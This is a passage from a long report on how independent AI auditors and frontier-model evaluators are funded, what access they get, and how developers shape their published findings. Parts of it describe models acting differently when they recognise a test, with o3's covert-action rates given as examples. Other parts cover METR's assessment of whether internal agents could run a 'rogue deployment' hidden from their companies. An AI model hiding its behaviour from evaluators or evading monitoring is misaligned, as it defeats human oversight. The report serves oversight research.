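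Schiff and colleagues conclude that most outside auditors of AI ethics did not yet meet the usual standards of independence, access to evidence and open reporting. They consider it too early to call this a failure, because these auditors were also developing methods that later, more independent auditors could use. That view was reasonable for the market in 2022, but it is less reassuring now that the largest accounting firms sell both AI advice and AI assurance.

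Clients also decide what happens after the audit. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 28 of 43 auditors said they lacked a commitment from the company to deal with problems by a set date, and 80 per cent of auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. Some of those recommendations may have been bad, but an auditor who expects the client to ignore a difficult recommendation has less reason to insist on it.

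O'Neil suggested to Costanza-Chock and colleagues that naivety might be as much of a problem as dishonesty. Technically competent auditors may accept a narrow scope without realising that the client is using it to avoid bad results. If so, asking auditors about client pressure would miss some of the worst cases, because these auditors didn't notice the pressure.

### Paying clients do not always open their systems

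Auditors hired by a company did not always get the access they needed, and the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues gives little sign that they got better access than uninvited outsiders. Among hired contractors, 58 per cent said they lacked the data or technical access they needed, as did 50 per cent of outsiders with no contract. No in-house auditors reported this problem. The groups included at most 16 contractors and 11 outsiders, which is too few to draw any conclusion from the difference between 58 and 50 per cent.

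Auditors often have poor access because clients are disorganised. Auditors told Schiff and colleagues that clients could not find their own data, or the people who had made important decisions about a model. Suppliers can also limit access. Davis and colleagues cite an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, which relied on outside partners for data and models. This limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

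Other restrictions seem more deliberate. As an example of access dependence, a civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that the people who get inside access are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Participants also reported that companies left out or only partly disclosed important details, such as how they had sampled the data or which version of a model they had supplied.

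A journalist in the same study preferred to test systems from outside and said inside access "can actually be a trap", because the company decides what the auditor sees. But even researchers who don't depend on a company's fees may need its website, so the company can still make their testing difficult. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that collected data from volunteers. Facebook first suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, then backtracked when the commission called the statement inaccurate.

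### Results that stay with the client

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to any documentation, and only four linked to audit results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more. By contrast, half of the outside auditors who worked without a contract said they always disclosed their results.

O'Neil said she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". This is the clearest example in these studies of how a client's freedom to choose its auditor can weaken audits. An auditor who insists on publishing loses the job to one who does not, so auditors who want to stay in business stop asking for disclosure.

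Publishing audits seems to win auditors respect from others in the field. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to name the best auditors, everyone named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. O'Neil came first, with nine mentions. But Raji and Buolamwini, two of the study's three authors, were also among the favourites, so the survey may have reached many people who already admired their work. Companies may value different things when they choose an auditor.

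The private-sector auditors interviewed by Schiff and colleagues almost always wrote a technical report, but nearly all of these reports were for the client's own use. One auditor suggested that a client could have an internal report edited into a public one. Removing only trade secrets would be harmless, but the public could not tell whether the editing had also removed awkward findings, as with Meta's four-page summary on India.

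Two people told Ojewale and colleagues about more direct interference. One said an audited organisation had blocked publication of the results, and the other said an audited organisation had unduly restricted the audit's scope. They worked for a civil society group and a university, so they may have felt freer to complain than someone at a commercial audit firm. Ojewale and colleagues do not say whether the audited organisations were paying for the audits.

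### Auditors want compulsory audits more than accreditation

Of the 152 people who answered the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 95 per cent thought the law should require AI audits, though more than half of these wanted this only for high-stakes systems. About 42 per cent wanted to require companies to release full results and methods, and another 39 per cent wanted to require at least the main figures. Costanza-Chock and colleagues sometimes present such results as the views of auditors, but 96 of the respondents had never worked on an audit.

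Auditors who favour compulsory audits would gain customers from a law requiring them, so their support is weak evidence that the law would work. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes algorithmic auditing as driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. Self-interest explains auditors' support for disclosure less well, because publishing audits would expose their own mistakes. Required disclosure could still help careful auditors, because clients could no longer avoid publication by hiring a more discreet auditor.

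Accreditation of auditors was among the least popular of the 13 policies, and 75 respondents ranked it last. Respondents may have ranked it low because they thought other policies more urgent, not because they opposed it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues take seriously the worry that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, or shut out journalists and community groups that have exposed harmful systems. They still recommend considering it, partly because many auditors doubted that their peers did rigorous work.

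Respondents split almost evenly on whether the law should define what an audit involves. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing firm Parity, feared that without a definition a "rush of disingenuous businesses" would start selling audits. O'Neil feared that any legal definition would be too narrow. New York City's experience partly supports both fears. Its law prescribes a few ratios and leaves out disability and age, and almost anyone can set up as an auditor.

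A recognised standard would also help an auditor resist pressure from a client, because the client can't easily haggle over a test that every competing auditor would have to run. In the survey, only 7 per cent of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Schiff and colleagues found some progress, as their interviewees mentioned dozens of laws, standards and frameworks, but the most common complaint was still unclear regulation and the lack of proven methods. When a client asked how to measure fairness or what a new law required, auditors often had to decide for themselves.

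### What newer work adds

*Audit Cards* (2025) draws on interviews with ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies. Three of them said that people judge AI evaluators mainly by informal impressions of their work and standing. The paper also argues that, because companies grant access voluntarily, evaluators won't report more about how and on what terms they were selected until governments deal with gaps in regulation.

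Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* describes a 2026 workshop where AI assurers said that most assurance takes place before a system goes into use. This fits the earlier survey, in which 18 of 43 auditors lacked access to reports of harm from systems already in use. A company that commissions an audit only before launch may get an honest report without an outsider ever examining how the system affected its users. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large technology companies, wants policymakers to give outside assurers better access after launch.

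Davis and colleagues reviewed documents rather than auditors' opinions. They screened 4,259 and kept 58 about system integration audits, which check how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with other systems and with users. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor". Most of the audits divided the work among several groups. These often included the system's own developers, so the auditee was partly auditing itself.

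The review by Davis and colleagues is better evidence of what researchers call an audit than of what companies buy, so it doesn't show that most companies audit themselves. About two thirds of the 58 documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and most came from academic journals and conferences. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024 and acknowledge that they may have missed work by industry and community groups.

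Partnership on AI has focused on how outsiders could come to trust assurers. It proposes registers, disciplinary procedures, regular tests of assurers' competence, reviews of their work by other assurers, and protected ways for whistleblowers to report misconduct. It also asks funders to support assurers at non-profits, which would give some assurers income that does not come from clients.

Its most useful suggestion for dealing with client pressure is that professional associations consider requiring members to let an oversight body see client information. The body could then compare an auditor's draft with the final report and ask why a finding was missing from the final report, without publishing the client's secrets. Clients would presumably have to accept this in their contracts, and some might prefer an auditor who didn't belong to such an association.

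### How candid are auditors likely to be?

Auditors who change their findings to suit clients have little reason to talk to researchers. Two thirds of the people whom Schiff and colleagues invited did not take part, and their experiences could be quite different. Auditors who do talk may be unable to describe the worst cases because of confidentiality agreements, or may not notice their own bias. Few of the people interviewed about New York's bias audits saw the fee itself as a problem.

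Auditors may also exaggerate their complaints about clients. They can blame poor access for thin work, and stories of obstruction strengthen the case for laws that would bring them more business. These studies therefore probably understate how often auditors give in to clients, and may overstate how often clients obstruct them. The complaints about publication are the most convincing, because outsiders can see how few results auditors publish.

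A better survey could make it safer for auditors to admit giving in to clients. Each auditor would privately toss a coin and answer "yes" if it came up heads. If it came up tails, they would say truthfully whether a client had ever persuaded them to soften a finding they still believed. Nobody could tell whether any one person's "yes" came from the coin. If 60 per cent of auditors said "yes", about 50 points would come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who had tossed tails. That is a fifth of that half, so about 20 per cent of all auditors would have softened a finding.

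But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 56 auditors, as in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, that 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Even with 1,000 auditors it would be about 6 points, and the sample would still need to include auditors who normally ignore such surveys.

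## Who pays for outside evaluations of frontier AI models?

Evidence about dependence on clients comes from AI evaluators as well as auditors. Several evaluators of frontier models publish lists of their funders, so outsiders can see who pays them. Some of these evaluators charge the companies whose models they test, while others refuse company money and rely on donations or taxpayers.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to describe their tests, risks and safeguards. It links each evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 with outside involvement. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some of them receive funding from developers they help to evaluate.

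Outside evaluators get most of their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some concentration would occur by chance. If 12 evaluators each had one funder drawn at random from six, at least one funder would support four or more evaluators about two thirds of the time. The study therefore compared the actual concentration with what chance would produce and found it significantly higher. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that funders influence results. Funding may be concentrated because few funders are interested in testing AI models.

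The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers sometimes use evaluators without naming them, so the true share of outside work may be higher than 32 per cent. Undisclosed fees would also make developers' funding look smaller than it is. The percentages count a test that took an afternoon the same as one that took six weeks.

### Fees, credits and free tokens

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It can pay them money, cover their costs of using its models, or both. Some assessors decline because of their own policies. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results, but the hope of repeat business could still influence assessors.

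OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio among the organisations it has worked with, but does not say which of them it paid. Irregular assessed GPT-5, and SecureBio created a test of virology skills that OpenAI uses. Anthropic also works with SecureBio. A general offer of payment does little to show whether Irregular or SecureBio depends on developers. Listing who paid for each test, and roughly how much, in each system card would be more useful.

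METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* adds that the non-profit cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction.

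METR refuses fees, yet its *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. It plans to spend the money on risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents, and research into what AI agents can do.

METR does, however, accept model access and free tokens from developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers normally charge for them. METR discloses the free tokens prominently but reports them separately from funding, while OpenAI counts credits for model use as a form of compensation. METR could therefore count as a paid assessor by OpenAI's definition but not by its own, so anyone comparing evaluators needs to check what "unpaid" means.

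### Evaluators that charge

By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers or users, argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It says it generally asks for the market rate but refuses fees that depend on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

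The ban on separate grants is sensible, since a developer could otherwise pay a normal fee for the evaluation and then reward the evaluator with a large donation. But Apollo Research's published norms do not mention sales of other products, which have become more important. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can also take investors' money (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised a first round of investment to build a product business, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. It planned to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using such agents, and to keep evaluating frontier developers' models.

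If a developer bought Apollo Research's monitoring tool and then hired Apollo Research to judge whether the developer's staff would notice a scheming agent, Apollo Research would face a self-review threat. There is no public sign that this has happened. Apollo Research has reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and can put its mission first, though one seat will exist only once the board grows. These directors could presumably object to such a contract, but the structure is too new to have much of a record.

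Apollo Research changed its legal form because it thought a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. METR's fundraising is evidence against that view, at least for an evaluator as well known as METR. Still, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. A smaller evaluator might have to choose between charging developers and closing.

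Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture involves much larger sums. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test models and safeguards with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, in building capacity for this kind of work. These figures are planned investments, not the price of an evaluation.

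Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither was available. This is a reasonable excuse for one developer acting alone, but it is less convincing for the developers as a group, because a few of them could set up a pool without waiting for a law.

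Accenture earns so much elsewhere that it is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's fees. Its other business with Anthropic is more of a concern. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Accenture also helps other companies and governments adopt AI. If its evaluators found that Claude was unsafe for some common use, they might embarrass colleagues who had recommended it to clients. But Accenture also has its own reasons to want the faults found, because it relies on Claude so heavily.

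### When taxpayers pay

Britain was early to pay for evaluations with public money. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) describes the £100 million that the government gave its Frontier AI Taskforce to have neutral third parties assess the risks. The government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, followed and has been evaluating models since November 2023. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its purpose as giving governments evidence about the safety of frontier AI.

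A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, so it can publish an unwelcome result without losing income. But it may still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may not welcome a public dispute with one. Public funding can also connect evaluators to each other. The AI Security Institute tests models itself and helps fund METR, so favourable reports from both would not come from entirely unconnected organisations.

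### FrontierMath and the questions OpenAI owned

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI models. The announcement did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In December OpenAI used FrontierMath to demonstrate o3, its forthcoming model, and on 20 December Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support (Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*).

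The delay was partly contractual. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only before the launch of o3. Even then, Epoch AI left out the more important fact that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions.

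Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role either. The contract does not excuse this, because it allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

OpenAI could gain an advantage even if its payment did not make Epoch AI lenient. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but a developer that holds the answers could train its model on them, or test several versions of a model and release the one that did best on these problems. Epoch AI doesn't accuse OpenAI of doing either. Still, a high score from OpenAI became harder to interpret, especially next to the score of a rival that had never seen the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to give rivals the same access.

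To deal with this, Epoch AI decided to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. If OpenAI's model did much better on the other 250, whose solutions OpenAI had, observers would have grounds for suspicion. But for a model that solves about half of the problems, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance, even if the two sets are equally hard. OpenAI also receives the wording of the 50 problems, so it could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them.

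Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Its disclosures are now much fuller. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of which is an audit of the benchmark's data. Epoch AI created the benchmark, so this sounds like another case of an organisation checking its own work, although the people who built the problem set may also be the quickest to find its mistakes.

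The list gives the size of large donations but not of contracts, and it may omit contracts worth less than $30,000. It shows that Google DeepMind had its AI mathematician evaluated on FrontierMath in 2026, but not what the company paid or what share of Epoch AI's income came from developers. Epoch AI says it prefers projects where it has full editorial control over anything it publishes. Editorial control would not have prevented the FrontierMath dispute, which was about ownership and disclosure.

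### Donors with a stake in AI

Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. If Coefficient Giving were a client, an accountant would call this extreme fee dependence. A donor usually cannot ask for a better test result, because it has no model to sell, but it can decide which questions get studied and whether the evaluator can keep operating next year.

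Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funds other evaluators. It gave Apollo Research about $2.2 million for general support (Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan adds that the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies going public.

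Evaluators who take no money from AI developers can still depend on a developer's share price if their donors' wealth is in its shares. A critical report published just before the developer goes public might reduce what those donors have to give. METR's rule against donations from frontier companies' employees addresses part of this problem, but the wording on its donation page does not mention investors or former employees who kept their shares. Epoch AI has accepted $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

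Such links are easy to overstate. People who fund research on AI risks generally want to hear about the risks, and some might be more disappointed by a reassuring report than by an alarming one, which would be a bias in the other direction. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation is exposed to ideological capture as well as capture by industry. An evaluator with ten unconnected donors would be better protected from either than one with a single donor, however well-meaning.

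### Shares, jobs and access

The people doing the tests may also have personal interests in the result. If an evaluator used to work for a developer and still holds $500,000 of its shares, a report that lowers the share price by 2 per cent costs that person $10,000. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research's policy is to keep such people off the evaluation. This is a good remedy for one or two staff members, but it would not work if half the team had come from the same developer.

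Organisations can also own shares. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies because it expects these investments to gain value in the situations where its work matters most. A single benchmark result will rarely change the value of a diversified portfolio, so the incentive to favour those companies is probably weak. It would be much stronger for an evaluator that held shares in only one developer.

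Job prospects are harder to regulate. Evaluators and developers need people with similar skills, so an evaluator's staff may reasonably expect a developer to offer them a job, perhaps at a much higher salary. They may then avoid antagonising people who could become their colleagues. But a developer might also prefer to hire someone known for finding serious flaws. Banning an evaluator's staff from working for developers for several years would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it would also make those staff harder to recruit.

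Free tokens matter more for the access that comes with them than for their cash value. An evaluator with METR's budget could buy plenty of access to models already on sale, but it can't buy access to unreleased models or workspace in the developer's office. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR receives no fee for this, but it couldn't do the work if Anthropic withdrew the access.

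The record so far suggests that an evaluator can criticise a developer and be invited back. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, including several new vulnerabilities. Seven months later Anthropic gave METR more access. But this is only one developer, acting under intense public attention, and others might react differently. METR is also too prominent to drop quietly, so a less well-known evaluator might take a greater risk by publishing criticism.

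Developers can also improve their results by choosing which ones count. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Each version's score depends partly on luck, so the best of many scores tends to overstate the model's quality, and the ranking can be misleading even if the website runs every vote honestly. The paper cites simulations by Singh and colleagues in which testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points. On the usual rating scale, this means winning about 57 per cent of votes against an equally good rival.

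### Would a common fund help?

Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared fund for assessments. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory version. Companies would pay fees in advance to an administrator that neither they nor the evaluators control. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

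This would largely stop evaluators from competing to please clients. It would also let evaluators such as SecureBio or Apollo Research earn money for their work without charging the company they were testing. A voluntary fund would be weaker, as Meta's Oversight Board illustrates. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, so it could not take the money back after an unwelcome decision. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, and Kalkar and colleagues regard this dependence on goodwill as the model's main weakness.

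Even a compulsory fund would get its money from a handful of companies, and an evaluator's staff could still own shares in those companies or hope to work for them. The fund could also pay for tokens, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model, so legislators would have to require both payment and access.

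## How much do frontier developers control what evaluators see and publish?

Frontier developers usually set conditions when they let outsiders test an unreleased model, and these often cover what the outsiders may publish. Most of the contracts are secret. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts below a post in which it offered to pay all its assessors. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, describes in its reports what developers let it see and what they made it leave out.

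### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI's excerpts come from agreements about testing models before release. One of them makes its own terms confidential, along with the evaluator's work for OpenAI and whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products and research. The evaluator may not disclose any of this or use it for anything except the work for OpenAI. The usual exceptions apply, such as for information that is already public.

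Businesses commonly keep contract terms confidential, but this means an evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers what OpenAI had the right to cut from the evaluator's report.

A separate clause lets the evaluator use its work in research, academic publications and teaching if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and has OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause as printed doesn't limit its reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its answer. The full contracts may contain limits that the excerpts omit.

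OpenAI has the most control over results from unreleased models, which the contract defines as any models, "including versions and snapshots", that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. Suppose an evaluator tests a snapshot in June and finds that it deceives users in 12 per cent of tests. OpenAI trains the model further and releases a later version in August. In September the evaluator still needs permission to publish the finding, because the June snapshot itself is still unreleased. The finding would also stay confidential if OpenAI shelved the model or used it only internally.

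Developers have good reasons for some secrecy before a release. An early report could reveal a company's plans to competitors or publicize a dangerous ability before safeguards are ready. These reasons weaken once the model is on sale.

Another, less restrictive excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has released to everyone. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times. The researcher may also disclose what a law or court order requires. None of the excerpts addresses whether an evaluator may voluntarily warn a regulator.

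METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports on OpenAI's models after OpenAI reviewed the drafts. This shows that OpenAI approves some reports, but not how many it has refused or changed.

A developer's right to approve reports can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators separately test a model with a serious flaw, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If the developer approves only favourable reports, the chance that at least one is published is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Its readers would not know whether other evaluators had found the flaw. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but its published terms would not prevent it.

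OpenAI was more open about disagreement when it prepared gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. It asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst someone could do with a modified version. OpenAI says it changed the method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. Readers could see where the assessors and the company had disagreed, which the approval clause doesn't guarantee.

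### How much access is enough?

Evaluators can test a model from outside, as its users see it, or get various kinds of deeper access:

| Access | What the evaluator can check | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|
| The model as users get it | How it answers and behaves | Most outside evaluators |
| The model's raw "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem | Whether it planned to deceive, or noted that it was in a test | Some of OpenAI's assessors for GPT-5; METR at four developers |
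| A version with fewer safeguards | Dangerous abilities that refusals would otherwise hide | OpenAI's assessors for biology and cybersecurity |
| The model's internal activity while it produces an answer | Signs of deception or test awareness that it does not write down | Anthropic's own researchers |
| Internal documents, tools and staff | How the company uses and supervises its models | METR at Anthropic |

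The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wants to leave these choices largely to developers. Under its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), developers would engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", give them only the minimum information necessary, and protect secrets such as training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

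The information an assessor needs depends on the job. The Forum distinguishes assessors who confirm the developer's own tests from those who apply their own methods, and from specialists who add expertise to the developer's team. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous level of ability. But the developer has usually judged how far away the model is, and an outsider might disagree after testing it. The Forum also admits that reviewing documents shows how a safeguard is supposed to work, not how it performs under stress.

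Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research institute AVERI, argues for much more access for evaluators. Its main reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently in it. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator who could see only o3's answers could not have run this experiment.

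Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its Claude Mythos Preview model, which found that the model put its awareness of being evaluated into words at a rate of 0.8 per cent but showed unspoken signs of it at a rate of 6.5 per cent. Finding those signs required access to the model's internal activity.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This is its main disagreement with the Frontier Model Forum, whose approach requires an evaluator to persuade the developer that more access is necessary.

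Apollo Research sells tests for deception, so deeper access would make its service more valuable. The o3 experiment is still good evidence that evaluators with ordinary access can miss a lot. The best objection to deeper access is security, because every outsider who has it could leak or lose a company's secrets. Apollo Research suggests doing the most sensitive work in isolated environments, but accepts that researchers still have to work out the technical details.

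To show that it can keep secrets, METR describes six levels of confidentiality, codenames for unreleased models, and training in which new staff practise responding to sensitive questions. Staff may use only public information when commenting on developers, and should avoid sweeping statements about them outside official publications. They also have to be careful about confirming that they don't have access to a model, because this could reveal by elimination which models they do have access to.

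These rules presumably help METR get access. But under them, a METR employee who knows from confidential evidence that a developer's claim is misleading can correct it publicly only through an official report, and the developer may have a say in that report.

### Four companies and a silent exit

The widest test of this kind of access so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' defences.

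Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication. METR made minor corrections and additions in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report or its conclusions.

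METR calls this a meaningful improvement because in some earlier work it had to submit its reports to companies for approval, as OpenAI's printed clause requires. However, a company that had not yet approved the use of its information could leave the project without METR telling the public. If a fifth company had joined, read in its private report that its safeguards were by far the worst, and left, readers would have seen the same four names and not known that a fifth company had taken part.

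Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a cut only when it considered the cut highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it describes as subjective. Companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without notice to readers.

METR writes in its Frontier Risk Report that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the project and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

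METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator would often drop a claim it could not defend. Its reluctance to challenge redactions is more troubling, because readers might have drawn different conclusions from the missing details. Neither METR nor anyone in the interview studies of commercial auditors described changing a conclusion to please a client, but METR was unusually frank in admitting that its relationships influenced what it published. Since METR received no fee from the four companies, its admission is good evidence that dependence on access can affect an evaluator without any payment.

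A reader commenting on METR's summary thought it showed the limits of voluntary evaluation, because METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. In a progress report for its donors, METR (2026) says that the deeper access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects, and that it can repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for each new model. Both views are reasonable, though a report for donors naturally emphasises the benefits.

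### Critical reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models since October 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions. It did something similar in early 2026 for a report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of that report, but METR had seen them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses both Anthropic's argument and its decision to remove those passages.

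These reviews could be quite harsh. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of a very low risk of catastrophe from models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests. It published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of the corrections Anthropic planned in response, and explained the differences.

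In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Anthropic considered the risk low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

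Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review corrects the overly optimistic impression given by the public version, but readers have to trust METR's judgment because they cannot see the examples.

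Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, none of them to the conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing criticism it could have blocked. But a veto would have been awkward, because METR's reviews had become regular and people would have noticed a missing one.

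METR had agreed the terms of that review before Anthropic announced broader access for METR on 15 October. In the announcement, Anthropic says it can't publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It wants evaluators to see this information and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public, but it can still require some redactions.

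METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious reason, because a public account of how to speed up AI research could make the risk worse. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart, because both would lead to the same cuts. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

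The terms of these projects differ a good deal:

| Project | Could a developer block publication? | What could it remove? | What could readers learn about the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests under OpenAI's strictest printed clause | Yes, by refusing written approval | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models | Nothing without OpenAI's permission |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but it could leave silently at an earlier stage | Its own non-public information | Only the cuts that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
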